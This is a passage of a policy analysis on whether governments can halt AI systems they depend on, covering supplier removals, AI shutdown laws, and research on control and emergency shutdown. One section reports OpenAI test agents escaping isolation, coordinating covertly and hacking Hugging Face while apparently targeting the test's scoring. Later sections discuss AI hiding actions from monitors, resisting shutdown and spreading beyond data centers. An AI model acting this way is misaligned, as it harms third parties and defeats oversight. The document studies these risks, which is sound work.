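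The Journal described the White House's review of SpaceX contracts as a search for waste. According to KSL's *White House reviews SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk feud simmers, sources say*, Reuters' sources said the White House wanted to be ready to retaliate, and one called the review "political ammunition". About $22 billion in contracts was at stake.

Officials decided they could not eliminate most of the contracts because the Defense Department and NASA needed them, according to the Journal's report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Aides Found Most SpaceX Contracts Were Vital* (2025). SpaceX's government work included astronaut flights, military launches and a classified network of spy satellites, but there is no public list of the contracts officials judged necessary. A few others faced further scrutiny. The Daily Beast's *Donald Trump Just Can’t Quit Elon Musk’s SpaceX* reported that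 the government had canceled none by late July.

The accounts rely on unnamed sources, but they tie the decision not to act to the lack of a substitute more directly than anything in the KPMG case does. They are limited as evidence about a safety halt because canceling the contracts would have prevented no harm. If the main purpose was to punish Musk, even a modest loss of launch capacity would have been a good reason to keep the contracts. Reuters also noted that it was unclear whether the government could legally cancel them.

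### Launch competition since the quarrel

The government tried to find alternatives. That same week, officials urged Blue Origin, Rocket Lab and Stoke Space to develop their rockets and spacecraft faster, according to a Washington Post report that KMJ summarized. In July 2026 the Space Force added two start-ups to the companies that can compete for its launches (Novelly, 2026, *Space Force adds two startups to military's growing list*). Yet by November 2026, 17 months after the quarrel, the United States relied on SpaceX at least as heavily as before.

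SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 national security launches in 2025, according to *Blue Origin rocket explosion shows ‘fragility’ of national-security launch plans* (Washington Technology, 2026). United Launch Alliance is the only other company certified for such missions. Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket was meant to become the third option, but in May 2026 it exploded and damaged the company's only launch pad. Boeing's Starliner will not carry astronauts again until 2028, according to *Boeing's Starliner won't launch astronauts until 2028* (Wall, 2026).

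In February 2026 the Space Force paused national security launches on ULA's new Vulcan rocket after a booster malfunctioned for the second time (*US Space Force pauses national security launches on ULA Vulcan rocket*). Vulcan flew again on November 15, carrying 40 of Amazon's satellites, but failed to reach orbit. It was ULA's first total failure in 20 years (Smith 2026, *Vulcan's Return-to-Flight Fails*).

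The Space Force's decision in February to stop using one of its two certified suppliers is useful counterevidence, because it made the Space Force more dependent on the other. But the Space Force could move launches to SpaceX, and SatNews' *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding* (2026) reported that it reassigned six in October. It also had a strong reason to be cautious, since a failed launch would have destroyed its own satellites. A government might be less careful with an AI model that mainly endangered other people.

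SpaceX plans to phase out Dragon and Falcon 9, its main rocket, and replace them with the much larger Starship (Slashdot's *As 'Falcon Heavy' Launches, SpaceX Plans Dragon and Falcon 9 Phase Out* (2026)). Politico reported that many military satellites are not designed to fit Starship (quoted in Political Wire's *Space Force Scrambles as SpaceX Retires Its Major Rocket* (2026)). When the Space Force recently tried to order launches for three missions, SpaceX declined and no rival offered a rocket, according to another account of Politico's story, InternetUA's *SpaceX може залишити Пентагон без ракет для запуску супутників* (2026).

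This ordinary business decision could do the government more harm than Musk's threat did. Novelly (2026) reported in *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"* that even before Vulcan failed, the research firm Quilty Space expected a shortfall of about 150 medium and heavy launches through 2030. The Space Force said it was confident that its providers could fly national security missions "in the coming months".

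### Governments that removed a supplier anyway

In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to find any antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky within 30 days and begin removing it within 90. Officials feared that Russia could use the software for spying, which Kaspersky denied. Congress then banned it from all federal systems, starting in October 2018. Some agencies struggled to find the software because other companies had built Kaspersky's code into their products, and contractors later had similar trouble finding Claude.

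In June 2024 the Commerce Department went further and banned Kaspersky's sales to anyone in the United States. Existing customers had about 100 days before their updates stopped. Both bans show that a government can remove a supplier fairly quickly, but they are weak evidence about suppliers a government depends on, because only about 15 percent of the agencies that reported back in 2017 had found Kaspersky on their systems, and many other antivirus products were available.

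The Chinese company Huawei is a better test because phone networks had come to depend on its equipment. In January 2020 Britain decided to let Huawei supply up to 35 percent of the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks. The United States then restricted Huawei's access to chips, and British security officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for its future equipment. In July the government ordered phone companies to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, accepting that this would delay the spread of 5G by two to three years.

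Congress ordered a similar removal in March 2020, mostly from small rural carriers that had bought Huawei and ZTE equipment because it was cheap. It budgeted far too little, so for more than two years regulators could pay carriers only about 40 cents for each dollar of approved costs, and many carriers asked for more time.

| Removal | Time originally allowed | What happened | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
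| Kaspersky, US civilian agencies | 90 days to begin | A legal ban took effect about a year after the order | No public total |
| Kaspersky, US customers | About 100 days until updates stopped | The ban took effect on schedule | No public total |
| Huawei and ZTE, small US carriers | One year from a carrier's first payment | Regulators granted many extensions | $1.9bn budgeted in 2020; $4.98bn approved in 2022 |
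| Huawei, central parts of British networks | Until January 2023 | The government moved the deadline to December 2023 | Included in the estimate below |
| Huawei, British 5G networks | Until the end of 2027 | The deadline has not yet passed | Up to £2bn, by the government's estimate |

The Huawei removals are evidence that a dependent government can still act, but that dependence determines how fast it acts and what it exempts. Britain set no date for removing Huawei from older 2G, 3G and 4G networks, where replacing it would have been more disruptive. The Pentagon made exemptions for Claude for the same reason. A seven-year removal may be reasonable when the danger is that China might someday exploit the equipment, but it would be useless against a model that could cause a disaster next month.

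The US government has acted much faster against a product that was already killing people. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the plane, and the United States did the same three days after the crash. It kept the plane grounded for 20 months, even though Boeing is one of two large makers of airliners and a major military supplier. Airlines could still fly other planes, including other Boeing models.

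The Justice Department was more lenient with Boeing itself. It reached a deferred prosecution agreement with the company in 2021 and asked a judge in 2025 to dismiss the revived case. Prosecutors gave other reasons for these decisions, so Boeing's importance is only one possible explanation. The contrast with the grounding still suggests that a government will stop a dangerous product more readily than it will risk losing the company that makes it. Most AI halts would be more like the grounding, since they would stop a product rather than prosecute its maker.

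### From rockets and auditors to AI models

Models are much easier to replace than rockets. The Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude, and most of that time was not spent on technical work. Established rocket makers have typically flown a new rocket two to four years later than planned, according to the Quilty report that Novelly cited. A government should therefore be less constrained in stopping one company's model than it was with SpaceX, at least if it has already approved a rival, but it would not have that advantage if it halted all frontier models.

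The harm from AI may also be far larger. Prosecutors said KPMG's clients had cheated the government out of $2.5 billion, and that money was already gone when they settled. In the invented example of three government functions, a 90-day halt cost an unprepared government $722 million. Again assuming the halt was certain to prevent the accident, officials would need to put the chance of a $1 billion accident above 72 percent to justify it. For a $100 billion accident, a chance of about 0.7 percent would be enough. Even a very dependent government therefore has good reason to order a halt if the danger is great enough.

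However, officials would have to believe the danger was real. Prosecutors had KPMG's confession, and regulators had two crashed planes, but a government might have to halt an AI model based on test results and a forecast. The losses from a halt would begin the same day and be easy to see, and if it worked, nobody could point to the accident it had prevented.

Musk could frighten the government by threatening to withdraw Dragon because the government wanted Dragon to keep flying. An AI provider could not pressure officials by threatening to withdraw a model they had just ordered it to switch off. Its leverage would come from everything else it supplies, such as older models, cloud services or engineers who help to protect government networks. An agency that buys all of these from one company gives that company more leverage.

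Andersen collapsed after losing its customers' confidence, and an AI provider might not survive a long halt either. A government can reduce that risk by stopping one model and leaving the provider's others running, as the Commerce Department did in June. A halt on all frontier models would cut off a large part of several companies' revenue at once, and officials might hesitate for the same reason prosecutors gave in the KPMG case.

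## Laws and bills that give the power to stop an AI system

An official who is willing to accept the losses from halting an AI system still needs the legal power to order the halt. Few governments have a law written for that purpose. Perez's legal study gives the fullest account of the existing rules. It examines how often anyone stops a harmful AI system and surveys forty laws, standards and company policies.

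### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez worked from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalog of reported harms. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents, the earliest from 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the remaining 1,400 for whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system and, if nothing had, whether someone could have stopped it.

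Perez fixed these questions before the models coded any of the 1,400 incidents, and registered the procedure for settling the models' disagreements before applying it to the full set. Both steps make it harder to adjust the method to get a preferred result. Perez then dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, for example because the harm would have been essentially the same without it, and kept 1,213.

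An action counted as a stop only if it interrupted the harm, so withdrawing a product after the damage was complete did not qualify. There was no stop in 972 incidents, or 80 percent. In the other 241, the most common stop was a company withdrawing its own system (76 cases), followed by orders from government agencies (58) and courts (41). Platforms or cloud companies cut off 34 systems. Built-in technical cutoffs, the closest thing to a kill switch, were the least common, with 32 cases.

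In the 632 unstopped incidents where a stop was possible but nobody had the authority or the means to carry it out, the missing element depended heavily on the kind of harm and on how independently the system acted:

| Kind of incident | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Harmful information | 236 | 50 | 83% |
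| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System that only returns an output | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System that assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| System that acts by itself over several steps | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The first four rows and the last three divide the same 632 incidents in different ways. Of the 30 technical gaps in the bottom row, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots, and only six involved software agents of the kind that governments are now adopting, so the row is less relevant to AI agents than it looks.

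In the remaining 340 unstopped incidents, someone could have stopped the system but did not. If dependence ever kept people from acting, it most likely did so in these cases, but the study does not explain why they held back. One of Perez's examples of missing authority involves a government's own work. American courts used the COMPAS software for years to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, despite evidence that its scores were inaccurate and racially skewed. Perez attributes its continued use to the lack of any body set up to suspend it, not to the courts' dependence on it.

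The numbers have several weaknesses. The database lists things that went wrong and became public, so it probably misses many halts that quietly prevented harm. The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80 percent of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 percent. Both models could also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed and changed the coding in five.

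The rule that counts deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps matters more than any of this. Perez tested its effect by reclassifying the 78 cases in which the rule had settled a disagreement, which lowered the legal share from 80 percent to as little as 68 percent. But the rule also appears in both models' reasoning for 249 of the 506 legal gaps. If those 249 counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would be only 41 percent. The claim that law is usually what is missing therefore depends heavily on this rule. The finding that most reported harms ran their course is much more robust, since settling the disputed cases the other way raises that share to about 86 percent.

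### Seven binding rules out of forty

Only seven of the forty documents in the survey contain a binding requirement to stop an AI system or service, or to make stopping possible. They are the European Union's AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's AI law and a California law on labeling AI-made content. The California requirement applies only when a customer modifies a system so that it can no longer label its output. The provider must revoke that customer's license within 96 hours of learning of the change, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

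None of the seven provides for a halt on training. By contrast, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said they would delay or withhold new models in some circumstances, but their policies have no procedure for stopping a model already in service. A promised halt can also be partial. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the highest level of cyber danger in its policy. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, but continued developing the model.

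The table compares the main laws and bills that a government might use in an emergency.

| Law or bill | Who may order a stop | On what evidence | What stops | Cost to dependent users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The organization using the system; national authorities can order a recall | Reason to think it presents a risk; an authority's own evaluation | One organization's use, or the system's availability in a country | Backup plans are optional |
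| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | No fixed threshold | The model's availability in the EU | Not addressed |
| Korea's 2020 informatization law | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The system or service | Only through a "good cause" exception |
| Vietnam's AI law | Government agency responsible for AI | A serious incident | The system | Not addressed |
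| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer | Conditions the developer sets in advance | Training, the model and versions under the developer's control | Developer must consider disruption to critical infrastructure |
| AI Kill Switch Act (pending) | US secretary of homeland security | A finding that a listed incident has occurred | Some or all of the provider's service | Officials must consider backups and infrastructure when writing the rules |

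### Europe's stop button and recall powers

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to include "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts the system in a safe state. Staff of the organization running the system can use it, but public authorities cannot. The organization must also suspend use of the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions.

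National authorities can instead order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system within a period they choose, up to 15 working days. That maximum is about three weeks, slightly longer than Fable 5 was offline in June. If the company does too little, the authorities can restrict or recall the system themselves.

The stop button was due to become mandatory on August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, according to National Law Review. These systems include AI used in law enforcement, education and critical infrastructure, so the delay affects much of what governments do. For AI built into regulated products, the date is now August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope, a European leasing industry group. A public body that buys a high-risk system today may therefore get one without a stop button,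 because the law does not yet require it. According to Perez, two of the national authorities' powers apply from August 2, 2026, including the power to act against a system that follows every rule but is still dangerous.

The act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of work and include most frontier models. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict such a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the original act, the Commission's enforcement powers over these models start on August 2, 2026. The postponements described above concern high-risk systems.

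The Commission can assess a danger without relying entirely on the provider's account. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a suspected risk, and the Commission can then demand access to the model and evaluate it. But the panel cannot compel access on its own.

The recall power comes with no rule about how hospitals or ministries would manage without the model. EU law generally requires official measures to be proportionate, so a provider could still raise its customers' losses in court, and that argument would be stronger the more those customers depended on the model.

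### Korea's emergency shutdown

Korea has the most direct emergency power in the survey. Under a 2020 law on "intelligent informatization", the head of any central government agency can ask a company to activate an emergency shutdown when necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to.

In an emergency, officials can use this power before anyone is hurt, and they can apply it to users of AI as well as developers and providers. That could include an organization running its own copy of an open-weight model, if officials knew about it.

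But under the law, the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could make a valid request that a company has no quick way to carry out. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole central government, with no body responsible for preparing to use it, would work in an emergency.

The "good cause" exception could matter when people depend on an AI system. A hospital might reasonably refuse to switch off a patient-monitoring system until nurses were ready to take over. A company might also cite good cause to protect its income. The article doesn't define good cause or specify who decides, so officials and the company could argue about this while the danger continued.

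South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister, after an investigation, order a company to stop violating its safety duties. This power is useful against a careless company but poorly suited to a sudden system failure when the company has followed the rules.

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, is clearer about who must stop a system. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the responsible agency can require a suspension without waiting to see whether they do. Systems already running have 12 months to comply, or 18 in health care, education and finance. During this time, the government can suspend one that poses a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred. The extra six months may reflect how difficult changes are in those fields, but they only give more time to comply and do not provide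 a plan for working without AI.

### California's vetoed shutdown requirement

California came close to enacting a shutdown requirement in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of very large models to maintain the ability "to promptly enact a full shutdown". The shutdown would have had to cover the training run, the finished model and every modified version under the developer's control. SB 1047 therefore covered halting both training and use, which none of the seven binding rules does. In some circumstances, operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a shutdown capability.

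The developer would have decided when to shut the model down. It would have had to state the conditions for a shutdown in advance and take into account the risk that stopping the model could disrupt critical infrastructure. This was a sensible attempt to make someone think about dependent users before an emergency. But a developer usually doesn't know what its customers could do if the model stopped, and it loses revenue if it sets the threshold for a shutdown too low.

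Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models without regard to where people used them. California and New York later passed laws that require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Neither law gives that authority the power to interrupt the model. New York's law takes effect in its current form on January 1, 2027.

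### The July break-in by OpenAI's agents

Congress took up the power to stop AI systems after AI agents attacked a company. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation found a way to communicate and set up a message board. They reached the open internet, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the outside investigators Perez cites, the agents seemed to focus mainly on how the test's automatic scoring worked.

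Hugging Face's staff and security agents detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from, because they only had to defend the company's own systems. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later. Until then, even a government with a perfect shutdown law would not have known which company to order to stop.

The break-in is evidence about detection and technical control, not about dependence. No public service needed the test the agents were doing, and there is no sign that anyone hesitated to stop them because of the consequences. The break-in also suggests that a shutdown law would be of limited use unless someone could quickly identify the source of an attack.

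### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to give the federal government the power to shut down AI systems. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

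Those companies would have to maintain the ability to stop the model from answering requests, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. The secretary of homeland security could order any of these measures after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. These measures halt the use of a model, and the bill doesn't mention halting a training run.

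The secretary can give an order only after finding that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind is unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. An incident can also qualify without any harm if the system hides its actions from a monitor, interferes with a lawful shutdown or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, the definition could include an agent that quietly removed a safety restriction to finish a routine job.

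The incident has to happen outside structured testing. If evaluators found that a model was able and inclined to attack a power grid, the secretary could not use the emergency power until the model caused an incident outside the test. This is a serious limit because the main purpose of a safety halt is to stop a dangerous model before it causes an accident. The public evidence for the June export-control order came from a test by Amazon, so the bill probably would not have authorized that order.

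The bill might not cover even the break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test and used a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems offered to third parties. A government lawyer could answer that the agents had left the test by the time they attacked another company, Hugging Face. The bill defines red-teaming, one form of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a court might accept either argument.

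### How the bill treats dependent users

The AI Kill Switch Act deals with dependence more directly than any of the laws in force that Perez surveyed. When officials write the rules on shutdown capabilities, they must consider whether to require a way to move dependent work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, and whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) noted that the bill raises concerns about continuity for businesses that use these models.

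An earlier version of a model can be a good substitute, as Opus 4.8 was for most users of Fable 5 in June, but it would not help if it had the same flaw. Under the bill, officials could also consider a backup requirement and reject it, and the agencies and companies that use AI would have no duty to prepare for a shutdown.

An emergency order from the secretary must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. Unlike the European rules for suspending a bank's supplier, the bill does not require the secretary to weigh users' losses in an emergency. This should make it easier to act quickly, but it would hurt users who have not prepared. The provider must notify users "to the extent practicable", which may be after the service has stopped.

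The bill could also conflict with President Trump's June memorandum, which bans vendor off switches. The bill would require a provider to keep the ability to shut down its models, with no exception for national security customers. Agencies could avoid the conflict by running their own copies of the models, but this would weaken the emergency power, because an order to the provider would not shut those copies down.

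A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force, giving an urgent halt time to work. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Perez notes that the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restoring service. This makes planning harder, because officials would not know how long an outage would last.

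A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. At the maximum rate, 25 days of fines would equal a year's income from the system for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold. A company that earned $40 billion a year from its models would take in about $110 million a day, so it could pay the fine and keep most of its revenue. The attorney general could also ask a court to intervene, which would probably be a stronger threat.

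The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress starts in January. Otherwise the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking leadership post on November 18, which should help the bill in the next House, where Democrats will hold the majority. The bill would still need to pass the Senate and would probably need the president's signature.

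### How the United States acts without such a law

For now, the federal government relies on voluntary cooperation and on powers meant for other purposes, like the export controls it used in June. Executive Order 14,409, published on June 5, 2026, directs officials to design a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release. Companies could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order states that this part does not authorize any mandatory license or approval for new models.

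The order also does not name an official who can halt a model. It divides security tasks among the homeland security, defense and Treasury secretaries, the White House budget director and the national cyber director. A week later, the government stopped Anthropic's models through a separate order from the Commerce Department, which had been assigned none of these tasks. Perez overstates the point by saying that none of the five officials was involved, since the Treasury secretary had been the contact for Amazon's warning and the Defense Department's National Security Agency had pushed for export controls.

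A government can sometimes limit a model's release just by asking. OpenAI restricted the first release of GPT-5.6 in late June at the government's request, though it did so under protest. Perez traces the government's influence to voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in 2024. The Commerce Department had also just forced OpenAI's main rival to withdraw two models, which probably made the request harder to refuse.

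The public did not yet have GPT-5.6, so no agency or hospital had to give up anything it was using. The episode is fair evidence that a government can delay a new model without a specific law, but almost no evidence about whether it can halt one that people already rely on.

Secrecy makes this informal system hard to judge. Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the government's process for advanced models were still confidential in August. In late September, President Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a public accord that recommends internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no provision for halting a model.

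A company that is asked, rather than ordered, to pause its work can choose a milder response. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects private communications and payments. According to the news site Digg, the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

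OpenAI and Anthropic replied in a joint statement on December 5 that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. There is no public evidence that the government's reliance on either company affected the request or the response.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposed slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. A pause in this research would also be much harder to verify than the withdrawal of Fable 5, because outsiders cannot easily tell which problems a company's researchers and models are working on.

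## Proposals to keep a halt possible

Officials with the legal power to stop an AI model may still find that too many people hold copies of it, or that too many services would fail without it. Most research on keeping a halt possible deals with the chips that models run on, and much less deals with how hospitals, banks and ministries would manage without the models.

### How governments could lose the option

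Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that has argued for an international halt to frontier AI development. He asks whether governments, whatever they think of the risks today, could still restrain AI if they later decided they had to.

He assumes a regime in which states ban training runs above a set amount of computation and gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers. They would track new chips from the factory to make sure they all went to these data centers. They would also restrict research into training capable models with less computation or across many small sites. Each state would check that the others complied, since a country that stopped alone would risk falling behind its rivals.

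Barnett lists 15 developments that could make this regime much harder or impossible, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | People defeat the monitoring of chips | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new production | None |
| Limits on training | None | Developers learn to train across many small sites; research restrictions fail | Training keeps getting more efficient; new methods need far less computation |
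| Dangerous models | None | None | Someone trains one; its parameters get out; a model that can run and spread without people gets out |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; enforcement is too weak | Society depends on AI and supports it; power shifts among states | None |

A dangerous model here means one that could cause a catastrophe, could substantially help someone build such a model, or could do either after modification.

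It makes sense that dependence is rated easier to reverse than some of the technical changes. A ministry can hire clerks and rebuild its old procedures over several years, but nobody can make researchers forget how to train a model cheaply. But the ratings are one author's judgment, and he has no data on how long a dependent institution takes to recover.

Barnett also marks which developments cause or worsen others. Eight of them can lead directly to someone training a dangerous model. Dependence makes the problem worse once such models exist, but it is not one of the eight. Dependence and the political influence of AI companies make each other more damaging.

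His five main recommendations are for governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop ways to monitor chips, follow what new models can do, and start talks between the United States and China. None of these is meant to reduce dependence itself. He advises acting early because nobody knows in advance how many untracked chips would be too many. The same uncertainty makes it hard to say when a government has done enough.

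### When a halt on training spares existing users

Barnett's regime would spare dependent users by leaving existing models running, but only while those models are safe and rival states trust the monitoring.

If the danger comes from a model already in service, governments have to control its use. Barnett describes two ways to do this without switching everything off. Monitors could look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, or check that chips run only approved models. An agency whose work runs well on an older, approved model would lose little. But a finished model needs only a few chips to run, so inspectors would have to watch small clusters as well as large ones. He thinks this may be too difficult.

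If states do not trust the monitoring of chips, they may have to power off their chips. In the invented example of three government functions, a 90-day halt on training alone would cost those functions nothing, while powering off the chips for the same period would cost an unprepared government $722 million. Of the recommendations, reliable chip monitoring would therefore help dependent users most, because it could let them keep working while rivals check that nobody is training a new model.

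Existing models can also become more capable without new training if their operators let them reason for longer. A regime might then have to limit how much computation goes into a single task. That limit might affect long research projects but probably not ordinary office work.

Limits on training also weaken over time. Published estimates suggest that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. To give the same protection after two years, a limit would have to fall to between 1/9 and 1/3,600 of its original level. Barnett therefore expects any halt lasting more than a few months to need restrictions on research too.

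Barnett and colleagues also describe a simpler plan, which is to stop making new AI chips and leave the existing ones running. Rival states could check this fairly easily, because satellites and electricity records show whether a chip factory is operating. Users would keep their models but would struggle to replace failed chips or expand. The plan depends on acting before the world has built enough chips for dangerous AI. In mid-2025, Barnett and colleagues cited a forecast that AI computing power would grow tenfold within two years, so a moratorium starting now would probably leave much more computing power in place than one starting then.

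### What an emergency shutdown would need

Barnett and colleagues list four capacities for an emergency in which an AI system is already causing harm or has escaped its operators:

- Investigators need to find the physical machines running the system, for example through its internet address.
- Cloud companies, banks and online job sites need identity checks that stop the system from renting computers, moving money or hiring people.
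- Governments need last-resort measures for a system that has spread beyond data centers. The authors suggest research into shutting down parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses, and using cyber weapons.
- Stock markets, power grids and supply chains need fail-safes that keep one failure from spreading to others.

According to the paper, shutting down a system inside known data centers is relatively simple, but it is unclear whether anyone could shut down one that had spread to personal computers. Even finding it might be too hard. In July, OpenAI took four days to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, although they had not spread to personal computers.

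The fail-safes would be the most useful of the four for dependent services, because a power grid that can isolate a faulty AI system can also cope better when officials switch that system off. Cutting electricity would hurt those services far more than losing a model would. A government should therefore want to stop a dangerous system while it is still in a data center, even if doing so causes considerable losses.

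Some of the tools for a halt already exist. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues saw no technical obstacle to inspecting data centers or restricting what runs in them. Controls built into the chips had no working prototypes yet.

Governments also need people who know how to respond to an AI crisis. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) began to rate 65 actions a government might have to take in such a crisis, such as containing a deployed model, against 28 hypothetical crises. They finished rating 13 of the actions and judged that a competent government could improvise only one of those in time. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitutes, so the response could fail if a government was unable to carry out just one. The researchers consider these results tentative because no more than two people rated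 each item.

The cheapest and most convincing recommendation from Mengesha and colleagues is that governments should decide in advance which institution leads in each kind of crisis, and check its contacts with AI laboratories, cloud companies and allied regulators. Britain tested all 23 of its national emergency-response capabilities in 2026, but according to Mengesha and colleagues, no body is responsible for working out what an AI crisis would require across departments.

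### Concentrated chips and spread reliance

To keep chips easy to track, Barnett wants governments to restrict chip purchases by small buyers and encourage them to rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. This conflicts with the advice that users run some models on their own machines so that no provider or foreign government can cut them off. Concentrating computing power also means that one data center failure can disrupt thousands of customers, as Amazon's outage did.

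The conflict depends on which kind of backup a user chooses:

| Backup | Effect on officials' ability to halt AI | When it lowers the cost of a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Second provider, same data centers | Little change | If officials stop only the first provider |
| Second provider, another cloud | One more cloud company to reach in a general halt | If officials stop only the first provider |
| Open-weight model on the user's own chips | Weaker, because officials have to find each copy | If the order does not cover that model |
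| Staff and procedures that need no frontier model | No change | In any halt |

Working without frontier AI avoids the conflict because it requires no extra chips and creates no copies for inspectors to find. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that redundancy can keep a service going during a shutdown, but that extra copies of the hazardous system make the shutdown harder.

As a compromise, a ministry that wants its own open-weight model could run it on its own chips in a registered data center, where inspectors could find it but a provider could not withdraw it. This would be harder to arrange for military networks. Barnett warns that states may refuse to let anyone track chips at sensitive military sites. President Trump's June memorandum may put more chips at such sites, because it encourages agencies to keep models where vendors cannot switch them off.

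Concentration also benefits some governments much more than others. As Mengesha and colleagues note, cutting off computing power is easier in the country where the chips are. Under Barnett's approach, Canada or Britain would give up some independence and would have a say in a halt only if an international agreement gave them one.

### A working off switch and a service that survives it

Several measures address users' reliance on AI more directly. Some have advocates in the AI literature, while others are more common in fields such as electricity supply.

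| Measure | Closest proposal or precedent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to maintain the ability to stop | Perez | Providers and cloud companies build and test controls |
| AI-independent fallback | Perez, for hospitals, banks and utilities | Extra staff, training and offline records |
| Inventory of where models run | Forrester, for companies | Staff time, including at suppliers |
| Shutdown drill | Cybersecurity exercises | Work lost during the drill |
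| Contract terms for an ordered halt | Perez's interruption plans | Probably higher prices |
| Staged shutdown | Electricity rationing | Danger continues while essential users prepare |
| Compensation | US payments for removing Huawei equipment | Public money |

Perez would require every company that can halt an AI agent to keep that ability working and to use it when officials order it to. Before the agent entered service, these companies would agree on a binding plan for interrupting it. A binding plan matters because voluntary cooperation is fragile. When the Conficker computer worm spread in 2008, the companies and internet bodies fighting it formed a group that could not compel its members to do anything, because they were free to leave.

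An emergency order could go to cloud companies and the services that connect agents to their tools, as well as to the model's developer. Perez wants each order to name the activity it stops, limit disruption to other users and give reasons. The order would expire after a short period unless officials renewed it, and it would state the conditions for resuming service, so dependent users could plan for the outage.

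The main objection to an off switch is that a criminal who could imitate an official order could use it to shut down critical systems, such as a hospital's. Perez would therefore require companies to verify the sender's identity and authority, using equipment the AI agent cannot control. Some researchers want to build the switch into chips, which would stop unless someone regularly renewed their permission to run. That would help if officials lost contact with an operator, but a missed renewal could halt an essential service by accident.

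Perez also proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities be legally required to maintain a defined minimum of essential services when AI stops. A hospital would have to be able to sort patients by urgency, a bank to authorize payments and a water company to maintain supply. Each sector would set its own level. Current US continuity rules for health care, electricity and banking cover emergencies and recovery, but Perez found none that requires an organization to be able to deliver its service without AI.

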